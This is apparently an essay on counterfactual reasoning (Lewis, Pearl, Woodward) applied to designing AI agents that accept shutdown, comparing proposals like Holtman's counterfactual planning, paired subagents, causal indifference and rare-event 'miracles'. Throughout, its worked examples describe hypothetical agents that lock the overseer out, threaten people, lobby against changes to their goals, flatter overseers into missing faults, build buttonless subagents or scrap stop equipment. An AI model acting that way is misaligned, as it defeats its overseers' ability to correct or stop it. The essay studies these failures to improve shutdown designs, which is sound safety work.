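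The supposition is consistent, then, only because a dependence that held on the actual day fails at one point. Everything before that point is unchanged, and the usual rules apply after it. A small miracle does the same in Lewis's account. Pearl makes the comparison himself, saying that "principled mini-surgeries" replace Lewis's "elusive 'miracles'", and he calls the mechanisms behind his equations laws, "to be fancy". It is unclear from this whether he has removed the miracle or renamed it.

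*Of Miracles and Interventions* argues more directly that the intervention in a counterfactual usually never took place, so if determinism is true, its occurrence would be miraculous relative to the actual laws and initial conditions. This is correct, but it applies equally to every event that did not happen. It shows that the intervention cannot occur in a world with both our laws and our past, but not whether the laws or the past would have to differ.

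### An outside cause that sets the button

The philosopher James Woodward treats an intervention as an event with particular causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists the conditions that he and Christopher Hitchcock place on an intervention on one variable with respect to another. Take the two variables to be the press and the value of the day, and suppose that a telephone call distracts the overseer just as she reaches for the button. The call is an intervention if:

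- it alone settles whether she presses;
- it doesn't affect the day's value except through the press, as it would if the caller also told her to slow the machine down;
- nothing that causes it affects the day's value by another route, as the fault would if it both spoiled the work and led the foreman to ring;
- it leaves the other causes of the day's value, such as the condition of the machine, as they were.

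A friend who happens to ring at ten can meet all four conditions without any law failing. A natural process with the right causes and effects also qualifies. Jamming the button does not, because although it ensures B = 0, it also lowers the day's value by 1 unit through a route that bypasses the press. An agent that supposes the button unpressed therefore expects 10, while one that jams it gets 9.

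The designer could add the telephone call to the model as a background variable T, with T = 1 if the friend rings, and change the equation for the press to B := H × (1 − J) × (1 − T). Setting T = 1 then has the same effect on the press and everything after it as do(B=0) had before, but every equation still holds because T has no equation to replace. So whether a supposition breaks an equation depends partly on how much the designer includes in the model.

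The physical question remains open. The friend did not ring, so under determinism, a day on which the friend rang would still require a different past or a miracle. Any miracle would now occur near the friend's telephone rather than in the overseer's finger.

### Must an intervention be physically possible?

Woodward does not require an intervention to be physically possible. His example is the claim that the moon's gravitational pull causes the tides. Perhaps no physical process could change that pull without also affecting the tides in some other way, since anything massive enough to shift the moon would itself attract the sea. No physically possible event would then meet his conditions for an intervention. He still accepts the causal claim, because we can use Newtonian theory to calculate what the tides would do if the moon's pull alone were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's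 *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* add that physicists routinely calculate how a system would respond to an impulse concentrated at a single point, though presumably no real impulse is like that.

He does require that the change make sense and that we can use a well-supported theory to work out what would follow. We have no coherent idea of what turning a raven into a lizard would involve, so on this view species is not a variable anyone could intervene on. Setting the shutdown button to unpressed easily meets both requirements.

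Pearl's operator requires even less. The encyclopedia's entry calls it a "setting" intervention because it sets a variable's value without any condition on how the variable could have come to have it. Pearl (2015) defends this against Hernán and Taubman, who think the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined because losing weight through diet and losing it through exercise may have different effects. He replies that the do-expression refers to a hypothetical, minimal intervention and does not depend on any choice of method. Likewise, do(B=0) in the factory example does not distinguish between a telephone call, a loss of nerve and second thoughts. The agent gets a definite answer without having to rank them, but if the afternoon would go differently depending on which one occurred, its model has left out something that matters.

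*Interventionism* argues that Woodward's standard for possible interventions is too weak. His 2003 definition of a direct cause requires a possible intervention on it that would change the effect, and logical or conceptual possibility is enough. It is logically possible that a change in whether someone takes birth control pills is always followed by a change in whether she has epilepsy, so the definition makes the pills a cause of epilepsy. Restricting interventions to the worlds that Lewis ranks closest might solve the problem, but it would bring laws of nature back into a theory that was meant to do without them.

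This is a serious objection to a definition of causation, but it matters much less to the factory agent, which isn't trying to discover causes by surveying possible worlds. Its designer has given it the equation S := B, which determines what follows once B is 0. The objection does show that something has to constrain events after the intervention, whether laws or the remaining equations.

Being able to set a variable also doesn't show the designer which way an equation should run. As Hitchcock pointed out to Woodward, one can rewrite the equation for the tides, "set" the tides, and calculate a change in the moon. If the factory equations were H := B and F := H, setting B to 0 would darken the lamp. The designer writes B := H because changing the overseer's mind would keep her hand still, but holding her hand would not change her mind. That is a claim about what real interventions would do,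 so a designer needs something like Woodward's conditions to build the model, even if the agent needs only Pearl's operator to use it.

### Where the verdicts match Lewis's

Both accounts say that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. Lewis rejects the alternative in which the wire fails because the extra miracle would not produce an exact match with the actual world. Pearl rejects it because disconnecting the wire is not part of the smallest change that gets the button pressed. In the factory example, both accounts keep the lamp lit and the wish in place, and both break the link between the wish and the press. Woodward suggests that Lewis's ranking works as well as it does because it roughly picks out the relationships that continue to hold under interventions.

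Pearl's procedure can be translated into possible worlds by a method called imaging, which moves the probability of each world where the antecedent is false to the most similar worlds where it is true. The results agree with Pearl's if worlds with the same history count as equally similar and receive probability in proportion to what they had before. In the table, 0.2 moves from the day with a fault and a press to the day with the same fault, the same wish and no press. This gives the agent probabilities that a similarity ranking alone would not provide, but only for the variables in its model. The agent still has no probabilities for the different ways a press might fail to happen.

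### Where they part

The accounts diverge when one cause has many effects. Suppose the lamp alerts thirty overseers, each with her own button, and the agent, having seen the lamp lit, considers what would happen if none of them pressed. Setting the thirty button variables by intervention leaves the lamp lit. On Lewis's ranking, keeping the lamp lit requires thirty small miracles, while a single miracle in the machine keeps it dark, so that nobody has a reason to press. If thirty small miracles add up to a large one, the world with the dark lamp is closer. Consider the precaution that uses 1 unit and saves 4. The agent using interventions expects 9 with the precaution and 6 without it, so it takes the precaution, while the agent using Lewis's ranking expects 9 with it and 10 without it, and does not. Woodward uses a case with this structure against Lewis, and he seems to be right, since hiring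 more overseers is no reason to doubt a fault the agent has already seen.

Woodward's supposed worlds can also contain more miracles than Lewis's. *Of Miracles and Interventions* discusses his example of a driver who misses her exit because she is in the left-hand lane. If her car jumped instantly to the right-hand lane, it might startle or hit other drivers, and she might miss the exit anyway. An intervention must not have such side effects, so further miracles have to suppress them, and together these may amount to the large violation that Lewis's first criterion forbids. The paper also argues that one can get the same verdicts without causal terms, by stipulating which small miracles occur and which actual events stay fixed. If that works, then at least under determinism, Woodward's interventions are carefully placed miracles.

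Abrupt changes cause a different problem in a model with few variables. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* takes an example from Jonathan Bennett in which a dam bursts and sweeps cars off a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road then, nobody would have died, and nobody would have opened an inquiry into vanishing cars. But if the model records that cars entered the road a minute earlier, setting the later variable to "no cars" produces the inquiry. The factory agent could make the same mistake if an inspector investigates whenever the overseer wants to stop the machine and doesn't press. Under do(B=0) with the lamp lit, the agent would plan for the inspector's visit. Gallow replies that variables carry presuppositions and have values only when these are met. In practice, the designer must then choose variables for which the sudden change does no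 harm.

The operator also handles fewer counterfactuals than ordinary language does. Pearl notes in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* that the original structural account excludes antecedents of the form "had X been this or that", and he uses imaging to extend the account to them. The original account assigns no value to a counterfactual beginning "if she had pressed at eleven or at two" until someone specifies which time. It avoids Lewis's result that an unscheduled press would have come at the end of the shift, but only because it leaves the sentence unevaluated.

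Suppositions inside suppositions also go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals describes a light that is on only when two switches are both up. It seems true that if the light had been on, putting one switch down would have turned it off. But setting the light to "on" deletes the equation that connects it to the switches, so the switches no longer affect it. Similarly, after do(S=0), the factory agent's model has no equation by which any press of the button could stop the agent in the supposed day.

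### Can a model without laws contain a miracle?

The entry on counterfactuals distinguishes two views of structural equations. On the first, which it attributes to Woodward and Hitchcock, an equation is a basic counterfactual. B := H then means that the press would follow the wish if nothing else set it. Setting B to 0 doesn't make this false, because on the supposed day something else sets it. On the second view, which is Pearl's, an equation describes a mechanism or law. Replacing an equation breaks a law of nature only if the equation was a law of nature, and none of the factory's equations is. So the replacement is not a miracle on either view, in the sense that the puzzle about determinism requires.

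Suppose instead that a model's variables gave the state of every particle at every moment and its equations were the true laws. Setting one variable partway through while keeping the earlier ones would then violate a law. Pearl thinks that interventions disappear once the model includes the whole universe, since nothing remains outside it to intervene. Alexander Reutlinger disagrees, because one can imagine the whole state of the universe set differently at some time and use the laws to calculate what comes next. That calculation breaks no law unless the agent also holds fixed the actual history up to that point, which it has to do if it wants to keep the lamp lit for the reason that actually lit it.

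Gallow's account also allows a small model to include a variable M for the laws, where M = 1 if a law fails. In a model with only B and M, and no equation between them, setting B leaves M at 0, so no law would have failed. In another model, with only B and the initial conditions, setting B leaves the initial conditions unchanged. But Gallow does not allow all three variables in one model, because he requires every combination of values to be possible, and the laws and the initial conditions together entail the actual value of B. His critic objects that two correct partial models should combine into a larger one. The critic also doubts that a variable like M belongs in a causal model, since the other variables stand for local events such as the release of a brake.

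The first complaint seems stronger. A designer who wanted to know whether the supposed day keeps both the laws and the past would get a reassuring answer about each separately, but would not learn whether the day can keep both together. The factory model has no variable for the laws or the past, so do(B=0) replaces an equation and does not specify how a day with a lit lamp and an unpressed button could have come about.

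## Designs that plan as if the stop mechanism had been set from outside

The designer of an agent that plans with interventions must choose which equation to replace. In the factory example, existing proposals break the chain at the stop, the press or the wish. All three remove the agent's incentive to jam the button, since jamming it gains nothing on a supposed day that no stop can interrupt. But each creates a different mismatch where it breaks the chain, such as a pressed button that does nothing, and the agent plans for that mismatch too.

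### Cutting the link from the button to the stop

Holtman's counterfactual planning cuts the last link. He describes an agent with two diagrams, each a causal model like the factory's but extended over many time steps. One diagram represents the *learning world*, where the agent acts, which is normally the real world. The agent records its observations there, and a machine learning system uses the record to produce a prediction function. This function estimates how likely each next state is, given the current state and the agent's action.

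The *planning world* is a model that the agent builds inside its computer at every time step. The model starts from the current state, uses the learned prediction function to project the results of each course of action, and scores them with a reward function. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the planning world and performs that policy's first action in the learning world.

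A counterfactual planner uses a planning world that is inaccurate by design, whereas an ordinary agent uses the best forecast it can make. Holtman's simplest example is an agent that will act indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it never works toward benefits that would come later.

His safety-interlock agent has an operating mode, which is either "go" or "stop". While the mode is "go", the agent takes the action that the planning world recommends. Once it is "stop", the agent does nothing at every later step. Any of three conditions switches the mode to "stop":

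- someone presses the button;
- the agent has run for longer than a set time;
- the expected reward in the planning world exceeds a set ceiling, which Holtman treats as a sign that the agent has become too powerful.

The planning world has no operating mode. If someone presses the button there, the agent carries on. In the factory, a planning day with a fault therefore has F = 1, H = 1, B = 1 and S = 0.

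Holtman also defines an agent as indifferent to a variable X in the planning world if its expected reward is the same for every probability distribution that could replace whatever determines X. A designer can often check this without calculation by looking for a path to value, which is a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions through X to a reward. If X is downstream of a decision but not on any path to value, the agent is indifferent to it. In the original factory model, one such path runs from jamming through the press and the stop to the value of the day. Deleting the equation S := B breaks this path and leaves only the direct path from jamming to value, through which jamming lowers the value by 1.

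Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world from the agent in the learning world. Only the planning-world agent maximises the reward, and it has no interlocks to remove. The learning-world agent performs the actions that the planning-world agent chooses. Holtman therefore answers that the two agents are being confused when someone objects that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the interlocks limit its reward and remove them. The learning-world agent could be given its own reward function, with a reward of 1 for each action the design prescribes and 0 for any other. Defining one proves little, because such a function would make any behaviour count as rational, but the distinction between the two agents is sound for a machine that does choose its actions this way.

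### The same cut at an input terminal

Holtman expects people to get an agent's reward function wrong at first, so he also designs an agent with a terminal through which they can replace the function. Suppose first that the agent's planning world is accurate and that it scores each step with whatever function the terminal then supplies. It can use a step either to make 10 paperclips, which score 10 under the present function, or to enter a new function that gives 10<sup>10000</sup> whatever happens. Making paperclips scores 10 now and at most 10 at the next step. Entering the new function scores nothing now and 10<sup>10000</sup> at the next step, so the agent enters it. If people guarded the terminal, even a 1% chance of getting past them would have an expected score of 10<sup>9998</sup>, so the agent would fight them.

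In the safer version, Holtman redraws the arrows of the planning world so that the current reward function also scores all later steps. A new function still changes the terminal's signal, but that signal no longer affects any reward. Both actions then lead to the same reward at the next step, and making paperclips earns 10 more at the current step. If people replace the function, the agent builds its next planning world around the new one.

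Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, had already obtained the same behaviour with a compensating reward, which cancels any gain or loss to the agent from a change in its utility function. He tested it in a 25-step simulation of a car factory. At each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars worth 2 each, build 10 electric cars worth 1 each, or build 9 petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying. After the sixth step, unless lobbying delays them, people change the utility function so that each petrol car counts as −2. Each step of lobbying lowers the agent's utility by 2, while each step of delay raises it by 10, because the agent gets 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones.

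Without the compensating reward, the agent lobbied at every nonzero level of lobbying power Holtman tried. When each lobbying step delayed the change to the agent's function by two or more steps, people never made the change during the run. With the compensating reward, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then electric cars, however effective lobbying would have been. Holtman proves that such an agent always acts as it would if its present function were never going to change.

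This has a drawback that the simulation doesn't show. An agent that expects to keep its present goal has no reason to keep equipment useful only for a different goal, and Holtman lists as a known concern that the agent might dismantle all such equipment. If scrapping the electric-car line brought in a little money, the agent would scrap it at step five, just before people asked for electric cars.

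### What people do when their button is dead

The planning world also contains models of people, which the learning system has built from its observations of real people. If these models are accurate, they react to a button that doesn't work as real people would. Holtman reports that in his earlier simulations, people in the planning world who had no working terminal ended up physically attacking the agent. He says this has complex and counterintuitive effects on what the agent does in the learning world, where the terminal works.

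The factory shows how such an effect could arise. Suppose that if the agent keeps running when the overseer wants it to stop, she smashes the machine with a hammer and destroys half the day's work. In the planning world, leaving everything alone is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The agent can give up 0.5 units to lock the gate to the machine hall at dawn, which keeps her out and makes the day worth 9.5, so it locks the gate. But in the real factory the button is behind the same gate, so she can't reach it to press it on a day with a fault, even though the agent is indifferent to the press.

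Holtman describes a similar danger with threats. An agent that earns rewards for paperclips might threaten to kill people unless they help it make more. The people in the planning world believe that their button works, because real people do, so a threat is more likely to succeed if the agent first blocks the way to the button. The agent has no reason to try this if it expects people always to reach the button first, but if it expects a good chance of beating them there, blocking the button may be its best plan. The plan's expected reward may then exceed the ceiling, in which case the third interlock stops the agent, but if the reward stays below the ceiling, the agent has become unsafe.

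A designer can edit the planning world further. Holtman considers giving the people in it powerful weapons so that the agent expects to lose a fight, but he warns that this may make the input-terminal agent more dangerous, because of the attacks in his simulations. For that agent, it works better to delete weapons that real people have, since the agent will not prepare for weapons it cannot foresee. He regards the emergency stop on the agent's terminal as one such invisible weapon.

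The agent might also damage the button through a prediction error or a random exploratory action, as almost any agent that learns while it acts might. Or it might build a second agent, which would have no interlocks because interlocks don't help maximise the reward in the planning world. Pressing the button would then stop only the first agent. Holtman calls the general problem of stopping such subagents unsolved.

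### A specification and a theory

If pressing a stop button does nothing in a factory with sound wiring, that looks like a miracle. Holtman would answer that he uses causal models to specify agents, not as theories about the world. He illustrates the difference with a game in which a player throws two dice and adds up the numbers. When a player throws two ones and writes down 12, the model of the game is false if it is a theory, but if it is a specification, the player has made a mistake. Read as a specification, the planning world doesn't describe what a press would do in the real factory. The agent calculates with a model that lacks an arrow, which doesn't require any law to fail.

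This is a good answer to the objection that the agent believes in a miracle, but it covers only the missing arrow. The rest of the planning world is still a theory of the real one, because Holtman requires the learned prediction function to approximate the real environment. The agent therefore has to predict what real overseers would do with a dead button, and a wrong prediction leads to wrong actions. Its record will not help much if the real button has always worked. Holtman notes the same difficulty with another of his designs, an oracle that chooses its answers as if people would see only a blank screen. Its learning system has to predict how people would behave in front of a blank screen without any examples in its record.

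### Setting the button for two subagents

Another proposal from AI safety researchers cuts the causal chain one link earlier, at the button press, and builds the agent from two subagents. One has the goal of doing the work and plans under do(B=0) (button not pressed), while the other has the goal of shutting down and plans under do(B=1) (button pressed). In both subagents' models, the agent's actions cannot affect the button, so neither subagent has a reason to cause or prevent a press.

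Each subagent can veto a plan, in which case the agent takes a default action, so the two have to bargain. They can easily agree on much of what the agent should do. The first assumes that the button will stay up, so it loses nothing by agreeing to shut down after a press, and the second assumes that the button will be pressed, so it loses nothing by agreeing to work while the button is up. Both want the agent to read the button accurately, since each expects the reading to be in its favour. They disagree about actions that come before the press. For example, if the agent could start a second, buttonless machine at dawn, the first subagent would welcome the extra output, but the second would veto the plan if the machine would keep running after the press.

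The proposal has several acknowledged gaps. The obvious default action is to do nothing, but a subagent that wants a shutdown may be satisfied with that and veto all work, so its utility function has to rank some other outcome above doing nothing. The vetoes also don't determine how much each subagent gets of what it wants. And if someone can press the button at any time, the agent needs one subagent for each possible time of the first press and another for the case in which nobody presses it.

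The agent also treats the press as unrelated to its causes, which makes it easy to exploit. Suppose the bargain leads it to act as if the chance of a press were 0.5, whether or not the lamp is lit. When the lamp is lit, a stranger pays the agent 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if the overseer presses the button. When the lamp is dark, he sells the agent the same ticket for 0.5. Since the overseer presses the button exactly on the days when the lamp is lit, the stranger makes 0.5 every day. A third subagent that used the unaltered model and cared only about winning such bets might correct the odds, but it is unclear whether this subagent would leave the button alone.

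On a day with a fault, the first subagent plans for an overseer who wants to press the button, but supposes that the button stays up. If she reaches for the hammer, this subagent wants the gate locked, as Holtman's agent did, and the second does not object because it assumes the button is pressed. After a real press, the first subagent also has to keep supposing that the button is up while seeing that it is down. This does no harm if the two have already agreed what the agent will do after a press. If the first subagent had to make a new plan at that point, it would have to make sense of observations that its supposition rules out.

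### Setting the overseer's wish

A design called causal indifference intervenes one link earlier still. *Human Control* takes it from a 2016 post by Jessica Taylor about two problems with the idea. The agent considers two versions of the day, one in which an intervention makes the overseer content and one in which an intervention makes her want to stop it. With H = 1 for a wish to stop, it chooses the policy that maximises

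E[R<sub>N</sub> | do(H=0)] + E[R<sub>S</sub> | do(H=1)]

where R<sub>N</sub> is the value of the work, and R<sub>S</sub> is 0 if the agent stops and −k if it does not. In the factory, leaving the button alone scores 10 + 0 = 10, and jamming it scores 9 − k. If jamming were free, Holtman's agent would have no preference either way, but this one would still lose k by it. It also leaves the gate open. A content overseer has no use for a hammer, so locking the gate only costs 0.5 on the first version of the day, and on the second it keeps her from the button.

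For the same reason, the agent doesn't build machines that would ignore her. *Human Control* counts this as an advantage over compensating rewards, which leave an agent unprepared for a request to shut down.

The paper proves that if k is large enough and obedience is possible at all, the agent is obedient, meaning that it would stop if an intervention made the overseer ask, however unlikely she is to ask in fact. *Human Control* also requires the overseer to be vigilant, asking for a stop whenever her information makes stopping the better option for her, and the agent to be cautious, so that a stop never leaves her worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline. The theorem assumes that the agent's best policies meet both of these conditions.

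The paper also gives a counterexample in which they fail. The agent manipulates a person because doing so brings it extra reward, even though the manipulation sometimes keeps her from asking for a shutdown she wants. In the factory, suppose flattering the overseer at dawn makes her work faster, which adds 1 unit to the day, but also makes her miss a lit lamp half the time. Both versions of the day set her wish directly, so the missed lamp doesn't affect the agent's score, and the agent scores 11 with flattery instead of 10 without it. In the real factory, half of all faults then go by without a stop.

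A closely related proposal trains the agent on simulated days. For each day, the designer decides whether people want to stop the agent, regardless of what it does. If they don't, the agent earns points for its task. If they do, it earns points when someone presses the button and it shuts down. The agent therefore gains nothing by frightening people into stopping it or by acting harmless to avoid being stopped.

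A critic of this proposal imagines that people have seen what the trained agent is doing and actually want to stop it. The agent locks the doors and shields the button, reasoning that its score depends only on wishes to stop it that are caused by a miracle, whereas theirs has an ordinary cause.

The proposal's author replies that the agent can detect an intervention only through its observations, and that on some training days people already want to stop it because of ordinary causes. Setting their wish to "stop" then changes nothing, so the day looks exactly like a real one, and the agent loses points if it locks the doors. In the factory, if a fair coin sets the wish, a tenth of the training days have both a lit lamp and a wish to stop, and training would penalise an agent that resisted on those days.

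The critic answers that an agent could still learn to find out how the coin fell, for example by looking dangerous and seeing whether anyone objects. It might then apply this skill in real use, when nothing is set from outside, because training need not reward every use of a general skill. Evolution made people inventive, and they invented condoms even though evolution never selected for that. The author sees no incentive for such tests, because nothing the agent does in training changes the wish.

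The author's reply seems right for a single day, but an agent that works for longer gathers more evidence. With a fair coin, the wish fits the lamp on half of all training days, so the chance of ten fitting days in a row is 1 in 1,024. After ten days in the real factory, the agent would have strong evidence that nobody was setting the wish, and its behaviour would then depend on whatever its training had happened to instil. An agent that explicitly calculates the sum in *Human Control* avoids this difficulty. It can know that nobody sets the overseer's wish, because the interventions are steps in its calculation and it never expects to observe one.

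### How much of the stop mechanism each design protects

Indifference to a signal gives an agent no reason to spare the equipment that carries it. Holtman points out that the agent could turn the metal of the input terminal in his design into paperclips or use it for spare parts. He suggests putting the terminal far from the agent's factory and providing a nearby supply of parts and scrap that is easier to obtain.

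How much the other designs need this remedy depends on where they intervene. Suppose the agent can gain 2 units by scrapping one part of the stop mechanism, k is above 2, and the shutdown subagent uses its veto whenever a press would fail to stop the machine.

| Part for scrap | Stop set to "no" (Holtman) | Press set both ways (two subagents) | Wish set both ways (causal indifference) |
|---|---|---|---|
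| Wire from button to machine | Scraps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Button | Scraps it | Scraps it | Keeps it |
| Fault lamp | Scraps it | Scraps it | Scraps it |

The agents in the last two columns also plan for a day on which the overseer presses the button or wants to, and they lose something if no stop follows. They therefore look after whatever lies between the intervention and the stop, but they have no reason to look after anything before the intervention, because it supplies the press or the wish regardless. The shutdown subagent will even suppose a press of a button that the agent has already sold. *Human Control* finds that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to keep people properly informed, and scrapping the lamp is the factory's version of this weakness.

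A designer could go back one more link and set the lamp both ways, scoring the agent for its work when the lamp is dark and for stopping when it is lit. This would break none of the model's equations. The agent would no longer flatter the overseer, because it would now lose k for a missed lamp. But it would value its work only on days without a fault, so it would take no precautions against faults. The designer would also have to know in advance every event that should make the overseer want a stop, but a button is most useful for events nobody has thought of.

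*Human Control* proposes an algorithm that makes vigilance, caution and obedience constraints on the agent's policy. The algorithm guarantees these properties, which causal indifference only assumes, but the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the person's true utility function. As the paper acknowledges, a designer who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it, and would need a shutdown button much less.

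## Rare but lawful events in place of miracles

In most of these designs, the agent calculates as if something outside the factory had set the button or the wish, but nobody ever carries out that intervention. A designer could instead install a device that occasionally sets the button. If the device has a tiny chance of holding the button up, a day with a lit lamp and an unpressed button violates no law or equation. An agent that cares only about such days will plan as though no press were coming.

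### A die that can hold the button

Suppose the designer hides a mechanism under the button and has a machine roll a three-sided die, X, every morning. With a small probability ε the die shows "up", and the mechanism holds the button up whatever anyone does. With the same probability it shows "down", and the mechanism pulls the button down. Otherwise it shows "free", and the button responds to the overseer's hand as usual. The agent can see whether the button goes down, but it never sees the die. The equation for the press now has three cases:

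- B := 0 if X = up
- B := 1 if X = down
- B := H × (1 − J) if X = free

The designer then gives the agent this utility function:

U = q × [X = up] × U<sub>N</sub> + (1 − q) × [X = down] × U<sub>S</sub>

A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. U<sub>N</sub> and U<sub>S</sub> are the functions for normal operation and for shutting down, and q is a number between 0 and 1. On a free day U is 0 whatever the agent does, so free days drop out of its calculation, even though almost every day is free. Its expected utility is therefore

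ε × (q × E[U<sub>N</sub> | do(B=0)] + (1 − q) × E[U<sub>S</sub> | do(B=1)])

The do-expressions appear because the die is independent of everything else in the factory. On days when the mechanism holds the button up, the chance of a fault is therefore still 0.2, as it is under do(B=0).

With q near 1, the agent plans almost entirely for an unpressed button. With q at one half, it pursues the average of the two goals until the time for pressing has passed, and then pursues whichever goal the button indicates. It has no reason to touch the button, because using force on it makes no difference in the cases the agent cares about. But it has reason to gather resources early and postpone important decisions, since it will soon learn which goal to pursue. The examples below use q = 1.

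The design works even if the world is deterministic. The agent has not seen the die, so it can consider lawful days with different pasts, as it could at dawn before it saw the lamp. Even after the lamp lights, it cannot rule out days when the mechanism holds the button up.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) explains why such a design needs an event with a real chance of happening. Armstrong considers a chance event with two outcomes, one of which could, for example, set off explosives that destroy the agent. A correction like the one Soares and colleagues later used makes the average utility the same after either outcome, so the designer can make the explosion almost certain without giving the agent a reason to change the odds. In the factory, suppose a stop signal gets through unless a rare event blocks it. On a day with a press, the average utility is 0 if the signal gets through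 and 10 if it is blocked, so the correction raises the utility of a stopped day from 0 to 10.

If the signal could never be lost, the average for days when it is lost would be zero divided by zero, and the correction would be undefined. Armstrong therefore prefers a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment. The coin could obey deterministic laws, as long as the agent cannot predict how it will land.

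### A signal lost in noise

Another proposal uses noise instead of a die. A signal travels down a wire through a gas and almost always arrives intact, but there is a minute chance that the random motion of the gas molecules replaces it with a random signal. AI safety researchers have called this a thermodynamic miracle, although it is not a miracle in the philosophers' sense because no law of nature forbids it.

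In the original version, the signal switches on a second AI. In the factory, the button could send a stop code of 100 binary digits, and the machine would stop only if it received exactly that code. The designer makes the agent's utility constant on every day when the noise doesn't change the signal, so the agent's choices affect its utility only when the noise replaces the signal with a random string. A random string matches the stop code with probability 2<sup>−100</sup>, or about 8 in 10<sup>31</sup>, so the agent plans as if the stop will not come. It values leaving the button alone at almost exactly 10 and jamming it at 9.

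The agent's beliefs stay accurate. If the overseer presses the button, the agent fully expects the code to get through and stop the machine. Yet it does not prepare for this, because nothing it did affects its utility if the code arrives undisturbed. Let ε now be the probability that the noise intervenes. The agent gives weight to two cases, one where the noise replaces the code with something else, with probability ε(1 − 2<sup>−100</sup>), and one where the noise happens to write the same code again, with probability ε × 2<sup>−100</sup>. After the code has arrived, only the second case is left. The agent then acts as though the noise had rewritten the same code, although it knows that the code almost certainly came through untouched.

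The proposal assumes that the agent cannot cause such an event or make one more likely, and the designer has to define which events count. A computational variant replaces the gas with a predictor, which simulates the agent and sends the string of 100 digits that the agent considers least likely. If strings tie, it sends the first in numerical order. The predictor avoids any string that the agent rates as more likely than another, so the agent has to rate them all equally. The predictor then sends 100 zeros, which the designer can foresee and the agent cannot. This works only if the agent gives every string exactly the same probability and finds no way around the limits on its computation.

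### Lewis's quasi-miracles

Lewis wanted to exclude events like these, but his ranking fails to do so if the laws are chancy. Suppose the overseer does not press the button on a quiet day, and we ask what would have happened if she had pressed it at eleven. There is a tiny chance that, just after the press, every particle would have settled by luck into the state it was actually in. The rest of the day would then match the actual one exactly, and no law would have been broken. Under Lewis's second criterion, exact match makes a world closer, so this world is closer than any in which the agent stops. Williams (2007), in *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, describes someone who walks along a cliff one day and plays football the next. Lewis's ranking implies that if this person had thrown himself off the cliff, he would still have played football.

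Lewis called such coincidences quasi-miracles and held that they make a world less similar to ours, even though they break no laws. The outcomes in a quasi-miracle must form a remarkable pattern, as if coordinated. Improbability is not enough, since every particular sequence of heads and tails is improbable. Noise that rewrites a stop code as the same stop code is an excellent example. Lewis would place worlds where this happens very far from ours, but once the code has arrived, the agent with the noisy wire cares only about those worlds.

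The word "remarkable" has proved hard to define. John Hawthorne imagines a monkey whose brain is in a state that gives it a 20% chance of typing a readable dissertation. Each exact way of typing one is both remarkable and extremely improbable, so each counts as a quasi-miracle, and Lewis's account implies that the monkey would type junk. Williams suggests that Lewis could count as remarkable only what would surprise an ideal observer who knew all the relevant facts. But that would define similarity using a counterfactual, which is circular because Lewis wanted to use similarity to explain counterfactuals.

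Hawthorne also points out that our own world contains remarkable coincidences, such as the equal apparent size of the sun and the moon. If coincidences reduce similarity, a duller world might be closer to ours than ours is to itself. It would also follow that if one had moved one's leg slightly, the sun and the moon would not have looked the same size. Williams rebuts some of Hawthorne's arguments but thinks the case against Lewis's version is strong, and he replaces remarkableness with typicality, which he takes from Elga. *A note on Lewis on counterfactual dependence in a chancy world* (1999) argues that Lewis's refinement does not even establish that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war.

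A designer who uses the die avoids this dispute because she chooses which rare event counts and builds a device to produce it. With the noisy wire, she still has to say which movements of molecules count as an overwriting.

### A worthless ticket and a power switch

The die removes the broken law, but the agent is still as willing to make bad bets as the pair of subagents was. Suppose money counts towards the value of the day, and a stranger offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the lamp lights and the button stays unpressed. In the original factory, the ticket's expected payout is 0, because the overseer always presses the button when the lamp lights. With the die installed and ε = 0.001, the expected payout is 0.0002. But the agent values the ticket at 0.2, because a fifth of the days it cares about have a fault and an unpressed button. If the stranger charges 0.1, the agent buys a ticket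 every morning and loses almost 0.1 a day on average. It knows it will almost certainly lose, but the losses fall on free days, when its utility is 0 regardless.

The other problem is more dangerous. Suppose that an overseer who finds the button dead cuts the power, which makes the day worth 0. At dawn, the agent can pay 1 to distract her for the whole day, perhaps by setting off alarms in another building. On the days it cares about, its options are worth:

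- Do nothing: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Distract her: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent therefore distracts her, so she is not there to press a button that almost always works. The locked gate in Holtman's planning world had the same effect.

How much harm this does depends on when the agent has to act. If it could wait until it saw the button fail and distract the overseer then, its plan would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, and it would almost never need to carry out the distraction. The danger comes from measures it has to take early. The designer could tell the overseer never to cut the power, but then she could not stop the machine if the button really did fail, and she might not obey the rule anyway.

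### Ignoring the warning

An agent of this kind also ignores signs that a press is coming. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which develops an idea of Chris Olah's, describes an agent that plans under both do(B=0) and do(B=1), weighted by the actual probabilities of no press and a press. These probabilities may depend on the agent's actions, so it needs a policy that is best given the probabilities it produces.

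The discussion of this proposal includes a simple test. Someone tosses a fair coin, the agent sees how it lands and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses a button if and only if the coin landed heads. The agent scores 3 for a paperclip if the button is pressed and 2 for a staple if it is not.

| Policy | Agent's own estimate | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
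| Always make a staple | 1 | 1 |
| Paperclip after heads, staple after tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Staple after heads, paperclip after tails | 1.25 | 0 |

The sensible policy averages 2.5, but the agent chooses to make a paperclip every time. When it supposes that the button is pressed or unpressed, it leaves the coin unchanged, so the coin carries no information about the button. If the two products scored the same, the agent would have no preference among the four policies.

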